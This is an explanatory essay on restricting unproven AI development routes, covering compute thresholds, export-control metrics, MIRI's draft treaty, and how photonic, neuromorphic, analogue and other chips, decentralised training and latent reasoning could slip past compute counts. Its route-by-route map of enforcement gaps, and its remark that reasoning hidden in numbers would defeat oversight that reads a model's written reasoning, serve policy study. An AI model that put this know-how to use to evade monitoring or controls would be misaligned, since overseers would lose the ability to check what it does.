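# Restricting AI development routes before they work

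## Why anyone would restrict a technology before it works

Governments that regulate the most capable AI systems do it largely through computing power. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the processing power required is known as compute. Data, algorithms and skilled people matter too, but compute is by far the easiest to police. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, which can't be copied like files. Officials can measure compute and check the measurement. Finally, the chip supply depends on very few companies.

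*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that AI systems use most. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, sold for about $34,000. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

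Compute can be counted, so a law can set a limit on it. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies, at 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter scheme in a draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

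A threshold is only a proxy for danger, and people disagree about where to set it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks made a similar complaint in October 2026 about a draft US bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it would eventually cover ordinary start-ups. Early restriction is motivated by the opposite worry, that a dangerous system might one day need so little compute, or such different hardware, that no threshold would cover it.

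### Routes, inputs and early controls

Today's rules are designed for AI built by training large neural networks (deep learning) on known types of chip in big data centres. A *route* is any way of building more capable AI, defined by its hardware, its training method or both. An *unproven route*, such as using chips that calculate with light, has not yet matched the leading method at a useful scale. *Inputs* are the materials, tools, factories, design software, money, skilled people and knowledge a route needs. An *early control* is a restriction a government imposes on a route's inputs or research before the route works. Export limits on today's AI chips are not early controls, because those chips already work.

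"Before it works" can mean three different things, and the case for a control depends on which.

A route may never work because physics or mathematics rules out what its backers hope for. Restricting such a route would prevent nothing and still have drawbacks.

A route may work in the laboratory, on a small device or a small model, while its behaviour at full size is still unknown. Small-scale results are a poor guide to that behaviour. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho published in February 2026, cites an OpenAI researcher who says that many training ideas look good in small tests and disappoint in large ones. Ho also gives examples of the reverse. Training models to reason step by step, for instance, would plausibly have been a waste of time on the small models of 2019, but it became very important later.

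A route may also work but cost too much. Little then remains to discover, and the only barrier is price. Price deters companies that have a cheaper alternative, but it may not deter a government that cannot buy ordinary accelerators. Tight controls on the main route therefore make the expensive one more attractive.

### The case for acting early

The most developed argument for early control comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on technical AI safety for two decades before turning mainly to policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe, and they favour an internationally agreed halt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant to last for decades if necessary, so it restricts some research as well as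 large training runs. Their defence of that choice has three parts.

One reason is that algorithms steadily improve. Scher and colleagues assume, from the historical trend, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. If the factor is *r*, a run that takes *C* FLOP today takes *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years, and a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln *r* years. For *r* = 3, that is 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years. So a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the treaty's prohibition threshold, would take 10^22 in a little over four years and would not need permission.

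The effect on small clusters is just as large. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take four years to perform 10^24 FLOP and two weeks to perform 10^22. Hardware also gets about 1.3× cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or a hundredfold in about 3.4 years.

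Progress also comes in jumps. The standard example is the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that underlies today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute requirement by 7.2×, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. That may be too low. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers displaced. The transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy performance target, 29× at a harder one, and about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. A regulator who had looked only at small experiments would have badly underrated the transformer. I think one case is too little to support a general lesson, but it is consistent with MIRI's point that a jump may give little warning.

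The remaining part concerns methods other than deep learning. Scher and colleagues think these would probably need far less compute, in which case a treaty based on counting chips would stop working if they succeeded. They name no such method there and give no figure. Sastry and colleagues note that deep learning uses an unusually large amount of compute compared with older techniques such as classical planning, but those techniques never matched its abilities. This part has the least evidence of the three, and it bears most directly on unproven routes.

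*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments mostly cannot undo a mistake, which is a reason to restrict a technology early. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no one knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett rates new algorithms and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse because a published method cannot be withdrawn. A way of making chips without giant factories would also cause problems, but Barnett thinks one is unlikely soon because chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

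### How fast the requirement falls

The figure of 3× comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.4×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase of training, and leaves out the later refinements that now matter a great deal.

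Most newer estimates are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores fell. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Rates for single scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which a commenter reasonably took as a sign that the method is unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar direct comparison and found a median of about 10×, with the same warning about reliability. Ho's own best guess is now 10×, though he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A different measure counts only the fall in the price of running openly released models that is due to better algorithms, and it gives 3.2×.

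| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) | 4.7 |
| Price of running models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) | 3.9 |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 2.0 |
| Scher's forecast, for MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 1.5 |

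The difference between these rows is decisive for a rule meant to last three years, but it hardly matters for a twenty-year halt, because even growth of 1.5× a year compounds to more than 3,000-fold.

A more serious doubt is whether past rates would apply to developers whom a rule confines to small training runs. The usual estimate is that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period one by one and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, or about 1.5× a year. Most of the rest appeared only as training runs grew. However, their experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to 10^23. The pattern also may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute might push researchers to get better at small runs, as academic laboratories already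 do to some extent.

Small models catch up with larger ones quickly partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If a rule stopped developers from building larger models, they would have no new ones to distill, and small models would probably improve more slowly beyond the existing frontier. Developers could still distill the models that already exist.

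### Governing a moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the main reply to MIRI, arguing that compute rules can work even though compute requirements fall. Their paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studies a proposed security processor that would let the owner of an AI chip prove to others how the chip is used. They point out that an algorithm which helps a small developer usually helps a large one too, so those with the most compute stay ahead and can use their better systems to build defences before weaker actors catch up. On this view, a rule needs to govern only the most capable models of the day, and regulators can renegotiate its thresholds as the technology changes.

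Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the premise, since gains that grow with scale favour whoever has the most chips. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the rule's purpose. A moving threshold may well be enough to supervise the leaders while they keep building. But if the aim is to stop everyone at a fixed level of capability, the frontier no longer moves, and the fixed limit has to hold.

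Some dangers also don't depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon stays dangerous even if a better model exists, unless the better model yields a working defence in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that one always would, because some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of compute might turn out to pose a serious threat.

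Their reply is weaker against new hardware than against new algorithms. A better algorithm still runs on chips that regulators already count, but a new kind of chip may not be counted and may not benefit the owners of ordinary accelerators. Regulators can amend their definition of which chips count, as the United States did when it revised its chip export rule in October 2023. Aarne and Petrie write that smuggling then largely replaced legal workarounds. But a new definition is easier to apply to new sales than to chips already sold, which Barnett considers much harder to track.

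### Collingridge's dilemma

The dispute is an instance of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

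Barnett emphasises the second half of the dilemma. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so governments may pass a point of no return before they realise it. Barnett concludes that they should act early. But the same ignorance is also a reason not to restrict any particular route, because a government that cannot recognise a dangerous threshold will struggle to identify the one unproven route worth restricting among many that will fail.

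Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasting to solve this, advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later. Much of what Barnett recommends fits that advice: tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring developers to report what their models can do. A ban on research into a route fits less well, because it also stops the experiments that would show whether the route was ever a threat.

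## The unproven routes and how far each has come

Whether an unproven route would get round a rule depends on what the rule counts. The October 2023 version of the main US export control on AI chips measures Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. Chips that score 4,800 or more need an export licence for China and many other destinations, and an H100 scores about 16,000. The EU's AI Act and MIRI's draft treaty count training FLOP instead, and the treaty also counts chips.

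### Light that links chips and light that calculates

People use the term "photonic chip" for two different products. One carries data between ordinary chips as pulses of light. Companies already sell this kind, and data centres have used lasers and glass fibre for years. The other does part of the arithmetic with light, and no developer has trained a leading AI model on it.

Headlines often fail to distinguish computing with light from using light to move data between electronic chips. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a system from Peking University. *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy. Chiny połączyły chipy światłem* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish article on the same system, explains that programmable electronic chips still do the calculating, while silicon photonics and a large optical switch move data between them.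 The Shanghai government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026) reports that Lightelligence, a Shanghai photonics company, is helping to deploy a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the electronic chips on which most AI runs, and calls the project the country's first large-scale commercial use of the technology.

An optical link leaves each chip's total processing performance unchanged, so it does not exempt the chip from the US rule. It could still help a buyer who can only obtain weaker chips, because faster links let many weak chips work together more efficiently. The US rule of 2022 included a test of link speed, but the 2023 version dropped it.

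### How a photonic chip multiplies

Most of the operations in a neural network go toward multiplying a list of numbers (a vector) by a grid of numbers (a matrix). For *N* inputs and *N* outputs, an electronic chip needs *N*² multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the mainstream way to multiply a vector by a matrix optically is with a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. Each interferometer has two inputs and two outputs. A splitter sends the light down two arms, a small heater slightly delays the wave in one arm, and a second splitter recombines the two waves. The delay determines how much light leaves by each output. If the incoming waves have heights *a* and *b*, then at one heater setting the outgoing waves have heights 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and 0.8*a*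 − 0.6*b*. These two heights are the product of a two-by-two matrix and the vector (*a*, *b*), so the multiplication happens as the light passes through.

The squares of 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1 because an ideal interferometer neither creates nor absorbs light. A mesh of interferometers can therefore perform only the matrix equivalent of a rotation, and rotating *N* numbers takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 interferometers, or 2,016 for *N* = 64. To get any other matrix, engineers factor it into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Two meshes perform the rotations, and a row of attenuators between them performs the stretch.

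The advantages of photonic chips are that long optical paths don't slow signals down as long thin wires do, that many colours of light can share one channel, and that the multiplication itself uses almost no energy. News reports often say the chips are fast because light travels faster than electrons, which *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) calls a misconception. Light in a silicon channel moves at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a well-designed electrical line.

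### Where the saving goes

The numbers start and end in digital memory, so the chip must turn each input into a voltage that shapes the light, then measure each output and turn it back into digits. Zhu and colleagues model the power of a converter as *k* × 2^*b* × *f*, where *b* is the precision in bits, *f* is the number of conversions per second and *k* describes the converter's quality. Dividing by *f* gives the energy of one conversion, *k* × 2^*b*.

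One pass through the mesh takes 2*N* conversions and performs *N*² multiply-accumulates, so the conversion energy per multiply-accumulate is 2*k* × 2^*b* / *N*. With an illustrative *k* of 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules), one 8-bit conversion uses 2.6 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). That comes to 0.64 picojoules per multiply-accumulate on an 8×8 mesh and 0.08 on a 64×64 mesh. An H100 running at full speed uses about 0.7 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, including everything on the board. Even before counting the laser and memory, the small mesh has almost no advantage over the H100, while the larger one uses about a ninth of the energy. At 12 bits, however, each conversion uses 16 times as much energy, and even the 64×64 mesh needs 1.3 picojoules per multiply-accumulate.

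In simulations of three photonic designs, Zhu and colleagues found that converting signals and shaping the light used more energy than the laser or moving data. They call the steep rise in energy use with extra bits of precision a "precision wall".

Measurements of actual chips support the concern. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) reports that PACE, a packaged 64×64 accelerator, performs 4.21 trillion operations per second per watt excluding the laser, and 2.38 trillion including it. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the second figure equals 0.84 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, slightly worse than an H100. The same review gives 160 trillion operations per second per watt for another chip, Taichi, but that figure covers only the chip. Zhu and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in accounting, because some developers leave out lasers, converters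 or control circuits.

*Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) includes the converters in its estimates. The whole system would draw about 14.1 watts and take 843 nanoseconds to classify an image, which needs 249,480 multiply-accumulates. That is 48 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, nearly 70 times the H100's figure. A very small network is a harsh test, but the result shows how much energy the supporting parts can use.

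### How far photonic computing has come

An early photonic chip that recognised vowels had 56 interferometers, according to *Metadevices that compute* (2026). The best recent chips are far larger. *Integrated photonic computing* (2026) describes PACE, which has more than 16,000 components, and a processor by Ahmed and colleagues with four 128×128 cores. That processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second and runs standard models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, almost as accurately as an electronic chip. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, Ahmed and colleagues reported that it uses 78 watts of electrical power and computes at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H100, an electronic chip, does about 15 times as many operations per second at that precision and nearly twice as many per watt.

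Size remains a problem. *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) notes that neural-network layers commonly handle vectors with hundreds or thousands of components, far more than any universal interferometer yet demonstrated can handle. A large language model may use vectors of 8,192 numbers. To multiply one by a full matrix, a 128×128 core would have to work through 4,096 blocks, with new settings for each.

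Changing the settings of an interferometer mesh is slow. Zhu and colleagues report that a processor needs about 1.5 milliseconds to work out the settings for a 12×12 matrix. At 5 billion passes a second, light could go through the mesh 7.5 million times in that time. The delay matters most for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each word with the others, because the two matrices it multiplies both change with every input. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these meshes are fundamentally unsuited to attention. Training poses a similar problem, since it changes the weights at every step.

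Other designs avoid the weakness by encoding both inputs to the multiplication anew each time. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, one of these designs was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, but its density was only competitive with that of the much older A100. The result is promising, but the simulations modeled 8×8 cores at 8 bits, not a finished machine.

If photonic computing worked, the US chip rule might not cover it. The rule applies to integrated circuits with "digital processing units", and an interferometer is analogue, meaning it works with continuous quantities such as the height of a wave. A regulator could argue that the rule still applies because the electronics around the mesh are digital. The processor by Ahmed and colleagues would be allowed in any case, because its TPP is about 1,050. Compute thresholds have a similar gap, because the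 EU's AI Act defines a FLOP as an operation on floating-point numbers, a digital format. But that gap matters only if someone trains a large model on photonic hardware, and most demonstrations so far run models already trained on ordinary chips.

### The Shanghai laboratory

China has made photonic computing an official research priority. In June 2026 the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the lab as a joint effort with Lightelligence, which had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April.

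The laboratory is meant to make optical computing usable in industry. According to Jiang, in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, it will work on chip architectures, optical components, the integration of photonics with silicon, algorithms and commercial applications. Jiang presents it as part of China's attempt to overcome its limits on power and US restrictions on chips. The director, Zou Weiwen, calls photonic computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power" but says that fundamental scientific problems keep today's chips from reaching their theoretical performance.

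The announcement is better evidence of motive than of progress. It fits the concern that export controls on the main route make alternatives more attractive, although a country short of electricity for its data centres would have reason to fund photonics anyway. Lightelligence also works on optical links, so the laboratory could succeed commercially without making optical computing competitive.

### Neuromorphic chips

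A neuromorphic chip imitates some features of neurons. In an ordinary network, every artificial neuron passes on a number at every step. In a spiking network, a neuron adds up the signals it receives, lets the total leak away over time, and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. It then resets. Neurons that don't spike use very little energy.

Neuromorphic chips keep each neuron's weights beside the circuit that uses them. Ordinary accelerators use much of their energy fetching weights from separate memory, so local storage can save a lot of energy. But it takes up chip area, so a large model has to be spread across many chips.

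The main difficulty with spiking networks is training them. Developers train ordinary networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the result. A spike either happens or it doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Developers usually get around this by treating each spike as a smooth curve during training. This works, but they must also keep track of each neuron over many time steps, which GPUs do better than neuromorphic chips.

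Two papers from 2025 give an idea of how far neuromorphic computing has come. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to Intel's research chip. Preliminary measurements suggested that it ran up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small GPU and used half the energy. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built spiking models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. In the smaller model, about 69% of the possible signals were not sent. However, they started from an existing open model and trained on GPUs, so only the algorithm was neuromorphic.

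Some researchers build spiking networks that compute with light. *Photonic Spiking Graph Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Structured Data Processing* (2025) ran one hidden layer of a small network on a 4×4 mesh of interferometers, which is thousands of times smaller than the layers of a modern language model.

TPP is the rule most at risk. It assumes that a chip performs a steady number of operations of known bit length, but a spiking chip's work depends on how often its neurons fire. A spiking chip could therefore have a low TPP and still run a capable model. Using one would not get around a training threshold as long as developers train the model on GPUs first.

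### Analogue in-memory computing

This route also removes the traffic between memory and processor, but does so by performing the multiplication in the memory itself. Engineers build a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor's conductance, or how easily it lets current through, stores one weight. They then apply the inputs as voltages along the rows.

By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals its conductance times the voltage, *I* = *GV*. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the current at the bottom of a column is *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + … + *G*ₙ*V*ₙ, which is one entry in the result of a matrix multiplication. The grid does all its multiplications at once without moving the weights.

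Physical resistors are imprecise, though. Two devices programmed to the same value differ slightly, their conductance drifts over time, and heat adds noise. Converters add the same overhead per bit as in photonics. Writing new weights is slow and wears out some devices, which makes training hard.

The largest measured demonstrations are still modest. In 2023 Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five chips containing more than 140 million resistors in total. In 2025 *Analog Foundation Models*, by Büchel and colleagues, showed that language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters can be trained to tolerate simulated analogue noise and still perform about as well as digital models with 4-bit weights. In the same year Zuo and colleagues at Peking University used 3-bit resistors to invert 16×16 matrices to 24-bit precision by repeatedly calculating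 and correcting the remaining error. So low precision isn't a fixed limit, but each round of correction takes time and energy.

A third 2025 paper, by Leroux and colleagues, addresses attention, the operation that interferometer meshes cannot handle. They designed a memory of small capacitors that a chip can rewrite quickly. In their simulations, it reduced the energy attention uses by a factor of up to 10,000 and the delay by a factor of up to 100 compared with GPUs, and performed similarly to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. No one has yet built the full system, and attention is only part of a model's computation.

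The US rule is more likely to cover in-memory computing than photonics, because the rule's explanatory note names in-memory processors. However, the phrase "digital processing units" may not cover analogue ones. Total processing performance (TPP) is also a poor measure of these chips, since it rises with bit length and they perform well by using few bits.

### Superconducting and thermodynamic computing

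Superconducting chips replace transistors with Josephson junctions, switches in which current flows without resistance. A junction can switch in trillionths of a second and uses very little energy, but it must stay at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Even a perfect refrigerator would use (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones use several hundred. Superconducting chips also lack dense superconducting memory. Ayala and colleagues in Yokohama built a simple processor in 2020 with just over 20,000 junctions, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors. A mature superconducting processor would probably be digital and so would have a TPP like any other chip, but it could escape rules that identify AI factories and data centres by their usual equipment.

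Thermodynamic computing uses circuits that fluctuate naturally with random noise, which engineers arrange so that the pattern of fluctuation encodes the answer to a problem. This suits tasks that need random samples, such as generating images. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications*, by Melanson and colleagues, describes a 2025 circuit board with eight connected cells that could invert an 8×8 matrix. Another 2025 paper, by Jelinčič and colleagues at Extropic, estimates that chips based on the company's design could match GPUs on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That estimate is based on simulation, and the task is far easier than modelling language. A thermodynamic chip would perform no countable operations, so neither TPP nor a FLOP threshold would apply to it.

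### Decentralised training

The training routes need no new hardware. The most advanced of them is decentralised training, in which computers at many sites train one model over slow links. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some data and compute a gradient, the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. They then average their gradients before taking the next step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters in this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

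The best-known solution is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site holds a copy of the model and takes *H* training steps alone. It then compares its copy with the version it started from and sends only the difference. If θ is the shared model and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies at *M* sites, the average difference is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / *M*.

A second algorithm treats Δ as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared model. The sites download the updated model and begin again. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*, and Douillard and colleagues raised *H* to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

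Covenant-72B appears to be the largest run of this kind, measured by compute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Anyone with the right hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing at a time. Each needed eight B200 chips.

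Participants took 30 training steps between exchanges and then compressed what they sent. From each block of 4,096 numbers, they kept the 64 largest and stored each in 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. That takes 14 bits for every 64 numbers instead of 2,048 (64 × 32), which makes the message 146 times smaller. They saved what they left out and added it to later messages. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

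The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The new model did slightly worse on some tests of common sense. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models were trained on different data, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. But it shows that training over slow links need not ruin a model of this size.

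Two other approaches are aimed at participants with less computing power. In Covenant-72B, every participant had to hold the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, so that each computer held only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster, even though computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a similar run with 100 billion parameters and calls it the largest of its type, but it processed only 1.1 billion tokens, so it used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B.

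Developers can also use the approach in the last phase of training, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the better ones. Generating attempts needs little communication between computers, and each computer can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes a run called INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 computers did this for a model with 32 billion parameters.

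The size of the loss in model quality is less certain. Epoch AI cites evidence that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a central cluster for the same result. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a larger loss for a small model trained across three supercomputers. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for central training. Communication took only 6% of the time, so the slow links were a much smaller problem than the lost quality.

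Large companies have their own reasons to develop these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method that lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, so a failure at one doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that sometimes fail, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40% with one group of chips to 86% with sixteen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions and matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

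*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect several data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Regulators would find a pool of consumer graphics cards much harder to detect than a company's data centres, which remain easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, each of which would still be an enormous building project.

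Spreading a run over many sites does not change its total FLOP, so a compute threshold still applies in law, but enforcement fails. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU threshold applies and about half the amount that MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit, so the treaty would have required approval for the run. Each participant's eight B200s were equivalent to roughly 18 H100s, just over the treaty's limit of 16 for unmonitored chips. Agora is a better example of this enforcement gap. Its run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need approval, but a contributor using a home computer with one graphics card would be far below the chip limit.

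Decentralised training is the least speculative of these routes, but it has not matched the leading method. The largest models of late 2025 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralised way.

### Latent reasoning

Many current models reason by writing intermediate steps in words and reading them back as they continue. Each time the model writes a token, it reduces thousands of internal numbers to that one token. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds those numbers straight back into itself. This can carry forward more information than one token holds, but in a form people can't read.

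In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta tested a small model that reasoned in hidden steps instead of words. On a logic task that required planning, it solved 97% of problems, compared with 77.5% for the same model reasoning in words. On school mathematics it did worse, solving 34% compared with 43%. Training is the main obstacle. Developers have vast amounts of written reasoning for models to imitate but no examples of good hidden reasoning. Each hidden step must also wait for the one before it, which slows training on parallel chips.

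A related approach runs the same layers several times before the model produces a word. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, from October 2025, applied this to models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which matched conventional models of up to 12 billion on many tests. The models were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, a very large amount for their size. Each extra pass uses compute, so a looped model with a fifth of the parameters needs more than a fifth of the operations.

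Chip rules would still apply to models that use latent reasoning, and so would compute thresholds, unless the technique greatly reduced the compute needed to train a capable model. Latent reasoning would affect oversight more directly, because developers now check models partly by reading their written reasoning. Any commitment to keep that reasoning readable would mean little for a model that reasoned in numbers instead of words.

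### Learning methods drawn from neuroscience

Backpropagation needs precise error signals to travel backwards through the whole network, and most neuroscientists doubt that the brain works this way. Several research groups are looking for learning rules that adjust each connection using only nearby information.

Predictive coding is one of the most studied unproven routes. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the difference between prediction and activity is a local error. The network first adjusts its activity to make the total error as small as it can. It then changes each weight in proportion to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. Under some conditions, the result is close to that of backpropagation.

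The settling phase takes many steps, and in deep networks the errors tend to fade or explode before they reach the far layers. In 2025, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley described in *μPC* a way of scaling the network that let them train up to 128 layers. They tested it on simple image classification, a kind of task that ordinary networks mastered decades ago. No neuroscience-based rule has yet trained a competitive large language model.

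Learning methods that use local rules instead of backpropagation come closest to what Scher and colleagues warn about, a method other than deep learning that might need far less compute. People learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, so a more efficient method is at least possible. Current versions offer little evidence of one, since they usually need more computation than backpropagation for the same result. They could matter sooner in combination with neuromorphic or analogue chips, which cannot easily run backpropagation. That combination might fall outside both the chip rules and the training thresholds, and few of the hardware routes could do so without a way to train models.

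### The routes compared

| Route | Main obstacle | Maturity | Rule it would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic computing | Cost of conversion; small meshes; slow changes of weights | Working processors run small standard models, with less speed and efficiency than an H100 | Possibly the US chip rule; FLOP thresholds if used for training |
| Neuromorphic chips | Training with spikes; large models need many chips | Research chips run models with hundreds of millions of parameters | TPP, which fits irregular spikes badly |
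| Analogue in-memory computing | Noise, drift and limited precision | Measured on a network of 45 million weights; larger results come from simulation | TPP in part, though the US rule names in-memory processors |
| Superconducting computing | Extreme cooling; lack of dense memory | Simple processors with tens of thousands of junctions | Rules that look for ordinary chip factories and data centres |
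| Thermodynamic computing | Very small devices; few suitable tasks | Eight-cell circuit board; larger results come from simulation | TPP and FLOP thresholds |
| Decentralised training | Gathering enough compute; some loss of quality | 72-billion-parameter model, with about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of late 2025 | Site inspections and limits on chips per site |
| Latent reasoning | No examples to learn from; steps that cannot run in parallel | Small models match larger ones on some tests | Oversight that depends on readable reasoning |
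| Neuroscience-based learning | Slow settling; instability in deep networks | Simple image classification | FLOP thresholds, if it ever needs much less compute |

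## Spotting a route early

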